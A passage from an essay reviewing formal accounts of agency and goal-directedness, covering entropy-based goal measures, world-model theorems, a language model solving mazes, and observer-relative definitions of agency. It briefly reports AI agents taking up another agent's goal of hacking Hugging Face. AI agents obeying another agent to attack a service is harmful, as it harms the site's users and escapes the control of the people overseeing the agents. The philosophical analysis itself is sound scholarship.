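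They proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is the amount by which we can predict a policy better by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function.
2. For each level of expected utility that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies stand for agents that have this goal and differ in competence.
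3. Pick whichever of them best predicts the system's actual policy, and call its probabilities Q.
4. Compare its predictions with random guessing.

For a single decision, the result in bits is:

goal-directedness = average of log₂ Q(action taken) − log₂(1 / number of actions)

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, which are equally likely, and goes towards it with probability p. The best prediction uses the same p, so the score is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p):

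| What the mouse does | Score for wanting cheese |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 bits |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1 bit |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 1 bit |
| Always goes right, wherever the cheese is | 0 bits |

The mouse that always goes right is completely predictable, but assuming that it cares about cheese does not help predict it. The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because its behaviour depends on the cheese as closely as a hungry mouse's does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result can put a minus sign on the scores of such policies. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change the score. A longer task allows a higher score, up to 10 bits for ten two-way choices.

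MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and 30% of the time the wind blows it one extra square upwards. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. They scored each policy against these rewards and against the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network found. The scores use natural logarithms, so 0.69 corresponds to one bit.

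In one experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. When one action in ten was random, it scored 2.4 for the actual rewards and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. When half were random, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and when nine in ten were random, both were below 0.1.

In the other experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal became easier because it covered more squares:

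| Length of the goal region | Score for the actual rewards | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy, many policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, and a utility function that rewards only those squares explains its behaviour better. (The search for the best-fitting function guarantees only a lower limit, which is presumably why it came out below the actual rewards in the top row.)

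The measure therefore captures evidence that a system has a goal, but doesn't measure how much the system wants it. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. Someone hoping to win a lottery scores zero for the draw, despite having a preference about it. A system needs some power to score above zero, but it doesn't need to be ignorant. An all-knowing being that picked the best of a thousand worlds, and would never have picked another, would score about 10 bits.

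### Mice without cheese

Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to this measure use variations of one example about a mouse and cheese. In one variation there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, and wandering about counts as optimal. They conclude that, unless qualified, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

This is a good objection to any definition on which doing as well as possible is enough for having a goal, such as McGregor and colleagues' looser kind of attribution, because all policies do equally well when success is impossible. But it doesn't apply to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives every mouse in the empty grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote, and reply that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only because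 every behaviour scores zero. Kenton and colleagues' test can also distinguish a mouse that likes cheese from one that doesn't, provided that the experimenter puts some cheese in the grid.

Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem about influence applies, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states. The theorem does cover only models in which the choice has no causal path to the utility, but the definition gives the right answer without it. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is a coin toss, so assuming the goal can't predict the mouse's choices better than random guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result would change if the utility in the observer's model also depended on the mouse's route.

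Their other objections are more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their score depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. At the extreme, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues later proved a similar result. Kenton and colleagues' definition has the same problem but offers more ways to reduce it. An experimenter could swap the cheese for bread and see whether the mouse still comes, although no list of swaps will rule out every more specific goal.

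If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The measure can't represent this because it assumes a single decision-maker in surroundings that don't respond strategically. Kenton and colleagues' procedure allows for several agents, but when they applied it to a human and a robot with the same utility function, it counted the two as one agent. Rajcic and Søgaard note that exact calculations for interacting agents quickly become impossible. They infer that the models may be inadequate, not that such agents have no goals.

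Rajcic and Søgaard also criticised attempts to find goals inside a neural network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't directly encode goals, because networks with many different sets of weights can pursue the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim. Reordering a network's units changes its list of weights but not what it does, so raw weights are a poor place to look for goals. The network's activity while it performs the task may be more informative. Their example of a mouse is a better argument. The mouse looks for cheese but has learned only to look for something yellow, so a perfect description of its brain might not mention cheese. This is a problem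 for attempts to find goals inside a system, but not for the behavioural measures.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The awning example, in which the goal could be to keep off either rain or sun, showed that behaviour alone can't reveal both a goal and the beliefs that go with it. If we already know the goal, though, we can often work out the beliefs. Levine explains the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. To put numbers on it, suppose a program tries to cure as many patients as possible. Every patient has one of two infections, and each drug works on only one of them. Drug B cures 60 per cent of patients with the infection it treats, and we want to find out how effective the program takes drug A to be. We tell the program what share of patients have each infection, and vary the share until it changes drugs. If it switches to drug A once 40 per cent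 of patients have the infection that A treats, then 0.4 × A's assumed cure rate must equal 0.6 × 0.6. The program is therefore choosing as if drug A cured 90 per cent of patients with that infection.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalised this trick in a theorem that Levine describes. If an agent responds almost as well as possible to a wide range of changes in its surroundings, and we know its utility function, then we can infer from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. An agent that adapts well to many changes must therefore have information about causes, whereas Kenton and colleagues require only that an agent adapts.

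*General agents contain world models* proves a related result for agents that can pursue many goals. It concerns environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the chances of moving between them never change. The agent sees the current state completely. Its goals are chains of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then the hall, then the charger", or a choice between several chains. Two numbers describe its competence:

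- The goal depth, n, is the length of the longest chains it can handle, and must be greater than 1.
- The failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that we can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, and that the estimate is wrong by at most:

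√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and n is 201, we can estimate P to within 0.05 from an agent that succeeds as often as possible, and to within 0.1 from one that succeeds only a quarter as often (δ = 0.75).

The proof works by offering the agent bets on its own future. Suppose we want to know how likely a lever is to open a door:

1. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It must pull the lever 100 times, and the door must open either at most r times or more than r times.
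2. The agent has to commit itself with its first action, by turning left for "at most r" or right for "more than r".
3. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice, and when r is large, "at most r" is better. As we raise r, a perfect agent switches when r reaches the median number of openings.
4. If the agent switches at 30, the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.
5. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two ways are almost equally likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, it could switch anywhere from 29 to 31.
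6. We repeat this for every state and action.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that only has to be good at goals it can reach with its first action. Its policy can be perfect without containing any information about these probabilities.

The paper's experiment tested what happens when the conditions don't hold, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

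An agent "contains" a world model in this sense if somebody could calculate one from its policy. The paper does not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that the agent knows anything. Block's look-up table would also contain a world model if its answers were good enough.

### Seeing everything and seeing nothing

The agents in the theorem pursue goals while seeing the whole state of their environment, which would be impossible if pursuing goals required hidden facts. When the environment is random, they don't know how their actions will turn out, but the theorem also holds without this uncertainty. If each action has only one possible result, every outcome probability P is 0 or 1 and the possible error is zero. The better an agent is at reaching its goals, the more information its policy must contain, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agency depended on ignorance.

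The theorem is a good reply to the claim that competent pursuit of a goal requires limited information, but a weaker reply to the constitutive claim about preference, because its goals come from outside the agent. The agent is instructed to "open the door more than 30 times", and nothing in the mathematics makes that goal matter to it. The theorem also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it doesn't address the limits that come from being part of the world.

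*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see everything. The extended result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing about the lever from its choices.

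The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a robot with no sensors could be placed in a building and given the goal about the lever. Its best strategy is to turn left or right, whichever commits it to the likelier result, and then move at random forever. Because there is no deadline, it will eventually pull the lever 100 times. A robot with perfect eyesight could do no better, because the door opens or stays shut by chance. The robot's only intelligent choice is its first turn, which reveals how likely the door is to open.

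The robot never finds out whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it, because the goal refers to the real states of the world while the policy depends only on what the agent observes. McGregor and colleagues used the same gap when they hid the success signal from the system. Similarly, a parent who wants their children to be happy after the parent's death may get what they wanted without knowing it.

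Cifuentes considered the result counterintuitive and suggested two ways to avoid it. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, a robot without sensors could be perfect at all of them while knowing nothing about the building. If slow success counted for less than quick success, moving at random would no longer be the best strategy, and the theorem might fail.

Together, the two theorems cover agents that see everything and agents that see nothing, so both kinds of agent can be as successful as their situations allow when they have goals of this kind. This supports the irrelevance claim, but only for an unusual set of goals. If the robot had a deadline, how it should behave would depend heavily on what it could see, though seeing more wouldn't necessarily change what it was trying to achieve.

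### Language models on a grid

A common way to track the capability of AI agents is to measure the longest tasks they can complete about half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. According to Levine, this figure had reached about sixteen hours for software tasks by May 2026. It measures what agents can do but does not define what a goal is. Levine also mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, after another AI agent, rather than a human, gave them that goal. People who say that a program's goals really belong to its user would have to trace this goal back through an AI agent that nobody had told to pursue it.

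Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model under much more controlled conditions. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The model had to move through a maze to a goal square, one step at a time, and received the whole maze as text at every step. Arghal and colleagues showed it the whole maze because even the leading models they tried did badly when shown only part of one, often retracing their steps, and it was hard to tell poor ability from lack of a goal.

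The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six wall densities. There were ten mazes for each combination of size and density, and the model tried each maze ten times, for a total of 3,000 attempts. An attempt ended in failure if the model took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the mazes got larger and the walls denser. Like the chess program's mistakes, this decline is what one would expect from a system that is trying to reach the goal but sometimes can't work out how.

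Arghal and colleagues then reflected the mazes, rotated them, swapped the start with the goal, and exchanged rows with columns, all of which left the mazes equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A model that had only learned to drift towards one corner would have done worse on some of the altered mazes.

A different set of mazes contained a key:

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
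|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | Does not apply |

The model always fetched the key when it needed one. In the maze with a key and no door, it usually left the key alone, but 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. In the maze with two routes, it picked up the useless key about two times in three, although the other route was just as short. The model may have had a slight preference for keys, or it may have learned from stories and games that keys are worth having and sometimes failed to notice that this one was useless. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. Telling the model explicitly that the key does nothing, then checking whether the attraction disappears,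 could help distinguish them.

The key also provides a small test of Kenton and colleagues' definition. Removing the door changes what picking up the key achieves, and the model changed its behaviour without retraining. This looks like the adaptation that they require and thought most trained programs lack. But a fixed rule, "fetch the key if the map shows a door", would produce much the same result. As MacDermott and colleagues complained, whether the model adapted its policy or followed one policy that takes the map as input depends on how we describe the situation.

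Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to recover the model's picture of the maze and its planned moves. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, so some moves that were wrong for the real maze may have been reasonable given the model's picture of it. The model's activity contained more information about the layout and later moves before it reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so these results don't prove that the map guided the model.

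The maze results complicate the idea of an agent that sees everything. The model received the whole maze at every step, but the probes found a coarse map. In the world-model theorem, "fully observed" describes what the agent receives, and the maze model seems to have kept only part of what it received. A system with no limits on its input may therefore still have a bounded perspective, because it has to represent that input.

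## Agency relative to an observer or a choice of description, 2018 to 2026

The language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes picked up a useless key about two-thirds of the time. This may reflect a preference for keys, or bad planning by a system whose only aim was to reach the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour can't distinguish between explanations like these without an added assumption about what the system is likely to want or how well it reasons. Others have argued that whether something is an agent at all depends on assumptions the observer chooses.

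### One policy, four sets of goals

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, good and bad, and turns the reward function into a policy. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if it produces their policy.

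Suppose Omar eats a biscuit whenever the tin is on his desk but never fetches one from the kitchen. At least four explanations fit:

| Reading | What Omar wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To go without biscuits | Sensibly, but he gives in when one is within reach |
| Rational | A biscuit when the tin is on his desk, and none when it is in the kitchen | Always takes the better option |
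| Anti-rational | No biscuit when the tin is on his desk, and one when it is in the kitchen | Always takes the worse option |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

In the rational reading, the reward function gives 1 to whatever Omar does in each situation and 0 to the alternative, and the planner chooses the action with the higher reward. The anti-rational reading replaces each 1 with −1, and its planner chooses the action with the lower reward. An observer can construct both readings for any policy. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the rewards are.

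Watching Omar for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. McGregor and colleagues also found that many goals fit the same policy, but their observer could invent an environment for the system to believe in. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the real environment, but can't determine Omar's goal because the observer doesn't know how well he reasons.

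### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that prints out its planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest program for Omar's policy is 10,000 bits long, and each conversion below adds at most 100 bits:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can recover the policy by applying one to the other. No compatible explanation can therefore be shorter than 9,900 bits.
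2. Anyone who has the policy can build the rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings from it. Each of these therefore takes at most 10,100 bits.
3. All three are within 200 bits of the simplest possible explanation, whatever Omar really wants.

Simplicity can't separate the ordinary reading from its opposite either, because the opposite takes only a few more bits to write down. A planner could first swap the sign of every reward and then do what Omar's ordinary planner would do. If we give it his rewards with their signs already swapped, the two swaps cancel and his behaviour stays the same. On this reading, which sounds absurd, Omar wants biscuits, mistakenly tries to avoid them, and fails to avoid them when the tin is within reach.

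The results depend partly on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the ordinary reading had a one-digit program. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can briefly express operations such as swapping signs. They also argue, as a conjecture, that the ordinary reading is more complex than the three empty-looking ones. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of a buyer's biases would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity won't distinguish the ordinary reading from its opposite.

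This kind of tie would be harmless in physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out in discussing the result. But someone who wants to help Omar has to decide whether to hide the biscuits or put them on his desk. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that applies when every reward function is still possible. Whatever the helper does, under at least one of those functions the helper may fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

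People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

Looking inside Omar's head might provide more evidence, but it wouldn't remove every ambiguity. One chess program may give good positions high scores and choose the highest, while another gives bad positions high penalties and chooses the lowest. Nobody thinks the second program wants to lose. So a reward function with its signs swapped, paired with a planner that minimises it, may be only a different notation for the same preference. The readings of Omar disagree only if "reward" also means what is better from his own point of view, and his behaviour doesn't show which reading is right about that.

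### Forgetting the agent

An observer's prior knowledge of an agent causes a different problem. Suppose a friend drives Alice to the airport in a city she doesn't know. She can't predict any of the turns, but she is confident that they will arrive because she knows her friend is a competent driver. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power compares the result with a baseline. If the baseline is random turns, which would reach the airport once in 1,000 trips, the friend scores about 10 bits. If the baseline is Alice's own probability of arriving, which might be 0.95, the friend scores only about 0.07 bits.

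To get the higher score, Alice has to forget that her friend is competent while remembering everything else about the city. In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) objected that it isn't clear how to do this in general. He suspected that any exact method would have to detect the agent first, in which case optimisation power could confirm that something is an agent but couldn't be used to find agents. A reader replied that people manage this easily, for example by imagining a typical person in their friend's place. Demski agreed that this often works but doubted that anyone could turn it into satisfying mathematics.

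He proposed a definition based on the observer's honest beliefs instead. Roughly, Alice endorses Bob on some question if she would adopt his answer on learning what it was. For beliefs, the condition is:

P(X, according to Alice, given that Bob's probability for X is p) = p

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and Bob glimpses it as it lands. He identifies the side correctly nine times in ten and knows this, so his probability for heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. Alice hasn't seen the coin.

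1. The chance that the coin shows heads and Bob's probability for heads is 0.9 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
2. The chance that it shows tails and his probability for heads is 0.9 is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
3. If Alice learns that Bob's probability is 0.9, hers becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so she adopts his.

The same calculation works when his probability is 0.1. If Bob were overconfident and put his probability at 0.99, Alice's would still be 0.9, so she wouldn't endorse his belief. Bob doesn't endorse Alice's belief either, because learning that her probability is 0.5 gives him no reason to change his mind.

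Demski extended the idea from beliefs to choices. Selection endorsement covers choices whose value depends only on the option itself. If Alice wanted the shortest delivery route and would copy the one that the courier firm's program picked, she selection-endorses the program as looking for short routes. Control endorsement covers choices whose value also depends on the rest of the world. Suppose Bob wins £1 if he calls a coin correctly. If Alice had to make the call and learned that Bob had said heads, she would give heads a 0.9 probability of winning and say heads too. Alice doesn't have to want Bob to win, because the test is what she would do if she had his goal.

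Demski proposes that to control-endorse something is to see it as an agent. This expresses the intentional stance mathematically without requiring a baseline in which the agent is absent.

### When the observer already knows the best action

Now suppose Alice sees clearly that the coin landed tails. If Bob says heads, she will still say tails, so she no longer endorses his choice, even though Bob has not changed. If he were always right, she would agree with every call he might actually make, so the condition would technically still hold. But she would learn nothing from him, and a sign with "tails" painted on it would also meet the condition.

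Demski calls the kind of agency that disappears here Vingean agency, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds cleverer than one's own. Bob has Vingean agency relative to Alice if she thinks he knows everything she knows and perhaps more, so that she can predict what he will achieve but not how. If she becomes able to predict his every move, he no longer has Vingean agency relative to her. Nozick used the Martians to raise this possibility as an objection to Dennett, while Demski treats it as a fact about one important kind of agency.

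*Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a range of methods for predicting what something will do, from relying on its goals to simulating it. For example, an amateur who bets on the chess champion Magnus Carlsen relies almost entirely on Carlsen's goal of winning.

One reader of *Meaning & Agency* objected that if Alice plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, even if a weaker player would. Another thought that children are clearly agents, although adults do almost everything better. Demski replied that children often surprise him as they pursue their goals. He added that an observer can take a "smaller" perspective, with less time, memory or data, and ask whether the child would count as an agent from there.

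Under this reply, children still count as agents, but so do many other things. Someone who couldn't feel the wind but wanted to point into it would copy a weathervane, their best guide to its direction, and so would have to see the weathervane as an agent with that goal. A reader noted that we can predict that mountains will wear down without knowing the chemistry of erosion, although nothing in a mountain has beliefs. Predicting a result without knowing the steps is common wherever a summary leaves out detail, so this kind of predictability can't be enough for agency.

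Demski also hoped to use endorsement to measure degrees of agency. If Alice still follows Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but doesn't still follow Bob's after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more. A reader showed that such comparisons don't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Alice has to guess a hidden coin with help from three sources:

- Yusuf sees the coin and is right three times in four.
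- Zoe sees it and is right 99 times in 100, independently of Yusuf.
- A light comes on exactly when Zoe is wrong.

Alice follows Yusuf over the light, because the light alone tells her nothing about the coin. She follows Zoe over Yusuf, because Zoe is 33 times as likely to be right when they disagree. But she won't always follow Zoe if she can also see the light, because when it comes on she should guess the opposite of what Zoe says. So Zoe ranks above Yusuf and Yusuf above the light, yet Zoe doesn't rank above the light. This suggests that endorsement compares how useful sources of information are to Alice, which isn't the same as how much agency they have.

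### Four commitments

Alice's verdict changed because she learned something. Abel and colleagues argue that two observers could know all the same facts and still reach different verdicts, because each has made different choices about how to describe the system. They start from a definition much like that of Barandiaran and colleagues and conclude that applying it takes four commitments:

- A boundary, which settles what belongs to the system. A person's walking stick may count as part of the person or part of their surroundings.
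- A set of causal variables, or something similar, which settles whether the system is the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we usually trace the wall's movement to the ball.
- A criterion for a goal, which settles which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so.
- A criterion for adaptation, which settles which changes in behaviour count as responding to circumstances.

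They call the four together a reference frame. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames require a choice like the one about boundaries, but not the other three.

Whether a system is an agent can depend on what an observer counts as adaptation. Suppose a greenhouse vent opens above 25 degrees and closes below it. Two observers agree that the system consists of the vent, its sensor and its motor, that it is the source of its own movements, and that its goal is to keep the greenhouse cool. The first observer counts any change of output in response to an input as adaptation. The vent opens when the greenhouse gets hot, so it adapts, meets all four conditions and is an agent. The second counts only changes in the rule itself, such as starting to open at 23 degrees after a hot week. The vent's rule never changes, so by this standard it isn't an agent.

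The example shows that the word "agent" needs a more exact definition, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that agency does not exist apart from observers. Both observers agree that the vent responds to temperature and that its rule stays the same, and they disagree only about which of these facts matters. In the same way, people may agree on a hill's height but disagree about whether it is high enough to be a mountain.

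The phrase "reference frame" suggests a comparison with physics, where a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform. Physics also has exact rules for converting between the two measurements. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or formally proved their claim. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's emphasis on useful predictions could become a rule for doing so. Even without a justified rule, calling the choice "arbitrary" overstates their argument, because there may be good reasons to prefer some frames to others.

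### Agency as a feature of the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. They want a test based on how the system processes information, whatever it is made of. They sort systems into three classes, where I is the input, R is the output and ε is random noise:

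- Class I systems have no memory and only scale their input: R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t). The scale α may drift over time but doesn't depend on the input.
- Class II systems transform their input by a fixed rule T, which can involve memory of past inputs: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- Class III systems change the rule according to their own past outputs. The output is R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), and a further rule G then sets the next transformation: Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)).

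Three simple devices show the difference. Each receives the inputs 4, 10, 10 and 4, and the input before these was also 4:

| Input | Class I: doubles the input | Class II: averages the last two inputs | Class III: starts by doubling, and halves its volume after any output above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't sufficient. They simulated one electronic device from each class. When they plotted output against a repeating input, the Class II device traced the same loop each cycle, while the Class III device's loop slowly drifted because past activity was changing how the device responded.

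Anyone who runs the simulation will find these differences, but the classification depends on what we count as the rule. If we treat the third device's volume as part of its memory, the device always follows the same instruction: "multiply the input by the volume, and halve the volume if the result is above 15". Described this way, it belongs in Class II.

Kagan and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own Class II device, a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it. They note that its response may seem to change over time, but they count its rule as fixed because the equations and settings that govern its memory stay the same. But the equations that govern their Class III device also stay the same. They could reply that the Class III device's adaptive parts change more slowly than its ordinary memory, but someone would then have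 to decide how slow is slow enough, which is the choice about adaptation that Abel and colleagues describe.

The paper's classification of thermostats has a similar problem. It lists classic on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 needs memory, because at 20 degrees its output depends on whether the heating is already on. The simulated thermostat is simpler, since it changes its response on a timer, whatever its input.

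The condition also seems too strong. A being that knew everything from the start might have no reason to change its rule based on its past outputs. It would then fall outside Class III and couldn't be an agent, however well it achieved its goals. Like negative feedback, revising a rule is better understood as something limited systems need to do.

### Behaviour in new situations

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) concluded from Dennett's work that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed that the intentional stance explains the human concept of agency. But he objected that the stance could not support the argument that an AI system might do something new and disastrous, such as causing human extinction.

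That argument is a prediction about behaviour nobody has seen, usually made on the grounds that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. Those grounds are much weaker if "agent" only means that attributing goals to the system has predicted its behaviour well so far, because we would still need a reason to expect the same attribution to work in very different circumstances. Shah thought that reason would have to come from something else, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or of what its training tends to produce.

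Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors illustrates his point. Whether the program later heads for a blue door or for a red object depends on what training has put inside it. The observer's choice of description makes no difference to where the program goes. (Omar's case is harder, because the ordinary reading and its opposite make the same predictions in every possible situation.)

jbkjr replied that we could require an intentional description to work in new situations as well as old ones. Building such a description would take assumptions about the system's internal structure, but these would supplement the intentional stance instead of replacing it. Shah agreed with this. Their agreement weakens the idea that agency depends only on the observer, because whether a description will keep working depends partly on the system.

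### Three theses about observers and agents

The arguments so far concern three different claims:

- The attribution thesis: whether an observer has good reason to describe something as an agent depends on what the observer knows, can calculate and chooses to describe.
- The agency thesis: whether the thing is an agent depends on the observer.
- The viewpoint thesis: an agent must have a limited viewpoint of its own.

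There is a good case for the attribution thesis. Alice stopped relying on Bob when she saw the coin, and nobody can infer Omar's goals without assuming something about how he reasons.

But the attribution thesis doesn't entail the agency thesis. Suppose we define an agent, roughly as Kenton and colleagues do, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and suppose all observers use the same variables. One observer has only watched the mouse on ordinary ice, where it always goes right, and reasonably takes it for a simple device. Another has made the ice more slippery and seen the mouse switch to going left. They have good reason to describe the mouse differently, but it would adapt whether or not anyone tested it. Getting from the attribution thesis to the agency thesis requires the further premise that being an agent consists in being useful to describe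 as one. In the discussion of jbkjr's essay, a commenter called dxu made the related point that even if people can't be certain that the sky is blue, there may still be a fact about its colour.

The attribution thesis also does not entail the viewpoint thesis. Suppose Bob knows everything and can do anything. Alice would copy any choice he made if she had his goal, so by Demski's definition she sees him as an agent. An observer who already knew all of Bob's choices would have no use for that description. Whether it is useful to call Bob an agent therefore depends on the observer, even though Bob has no limits.

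The same example shows that even the agency thesis doesn't entail the viewpoint thesis. If being an agent simply meant having Alice's endorsement, Bob would be an agent relative to her without having a limited viewpoint. In Demski's account, the relevant limits are the observer's.

The agency thesis could lead to the viewpoint thesis if the agent were its own observer. People can't hold a complete model of their own brains, so they predict themselves partly by thinking about what they want. If something were an agent only when it had to predict itself this way, a being with a complete model of itself would not be an agent. But neither would a mouse that searched cleverly for food and never tried to predict itself.
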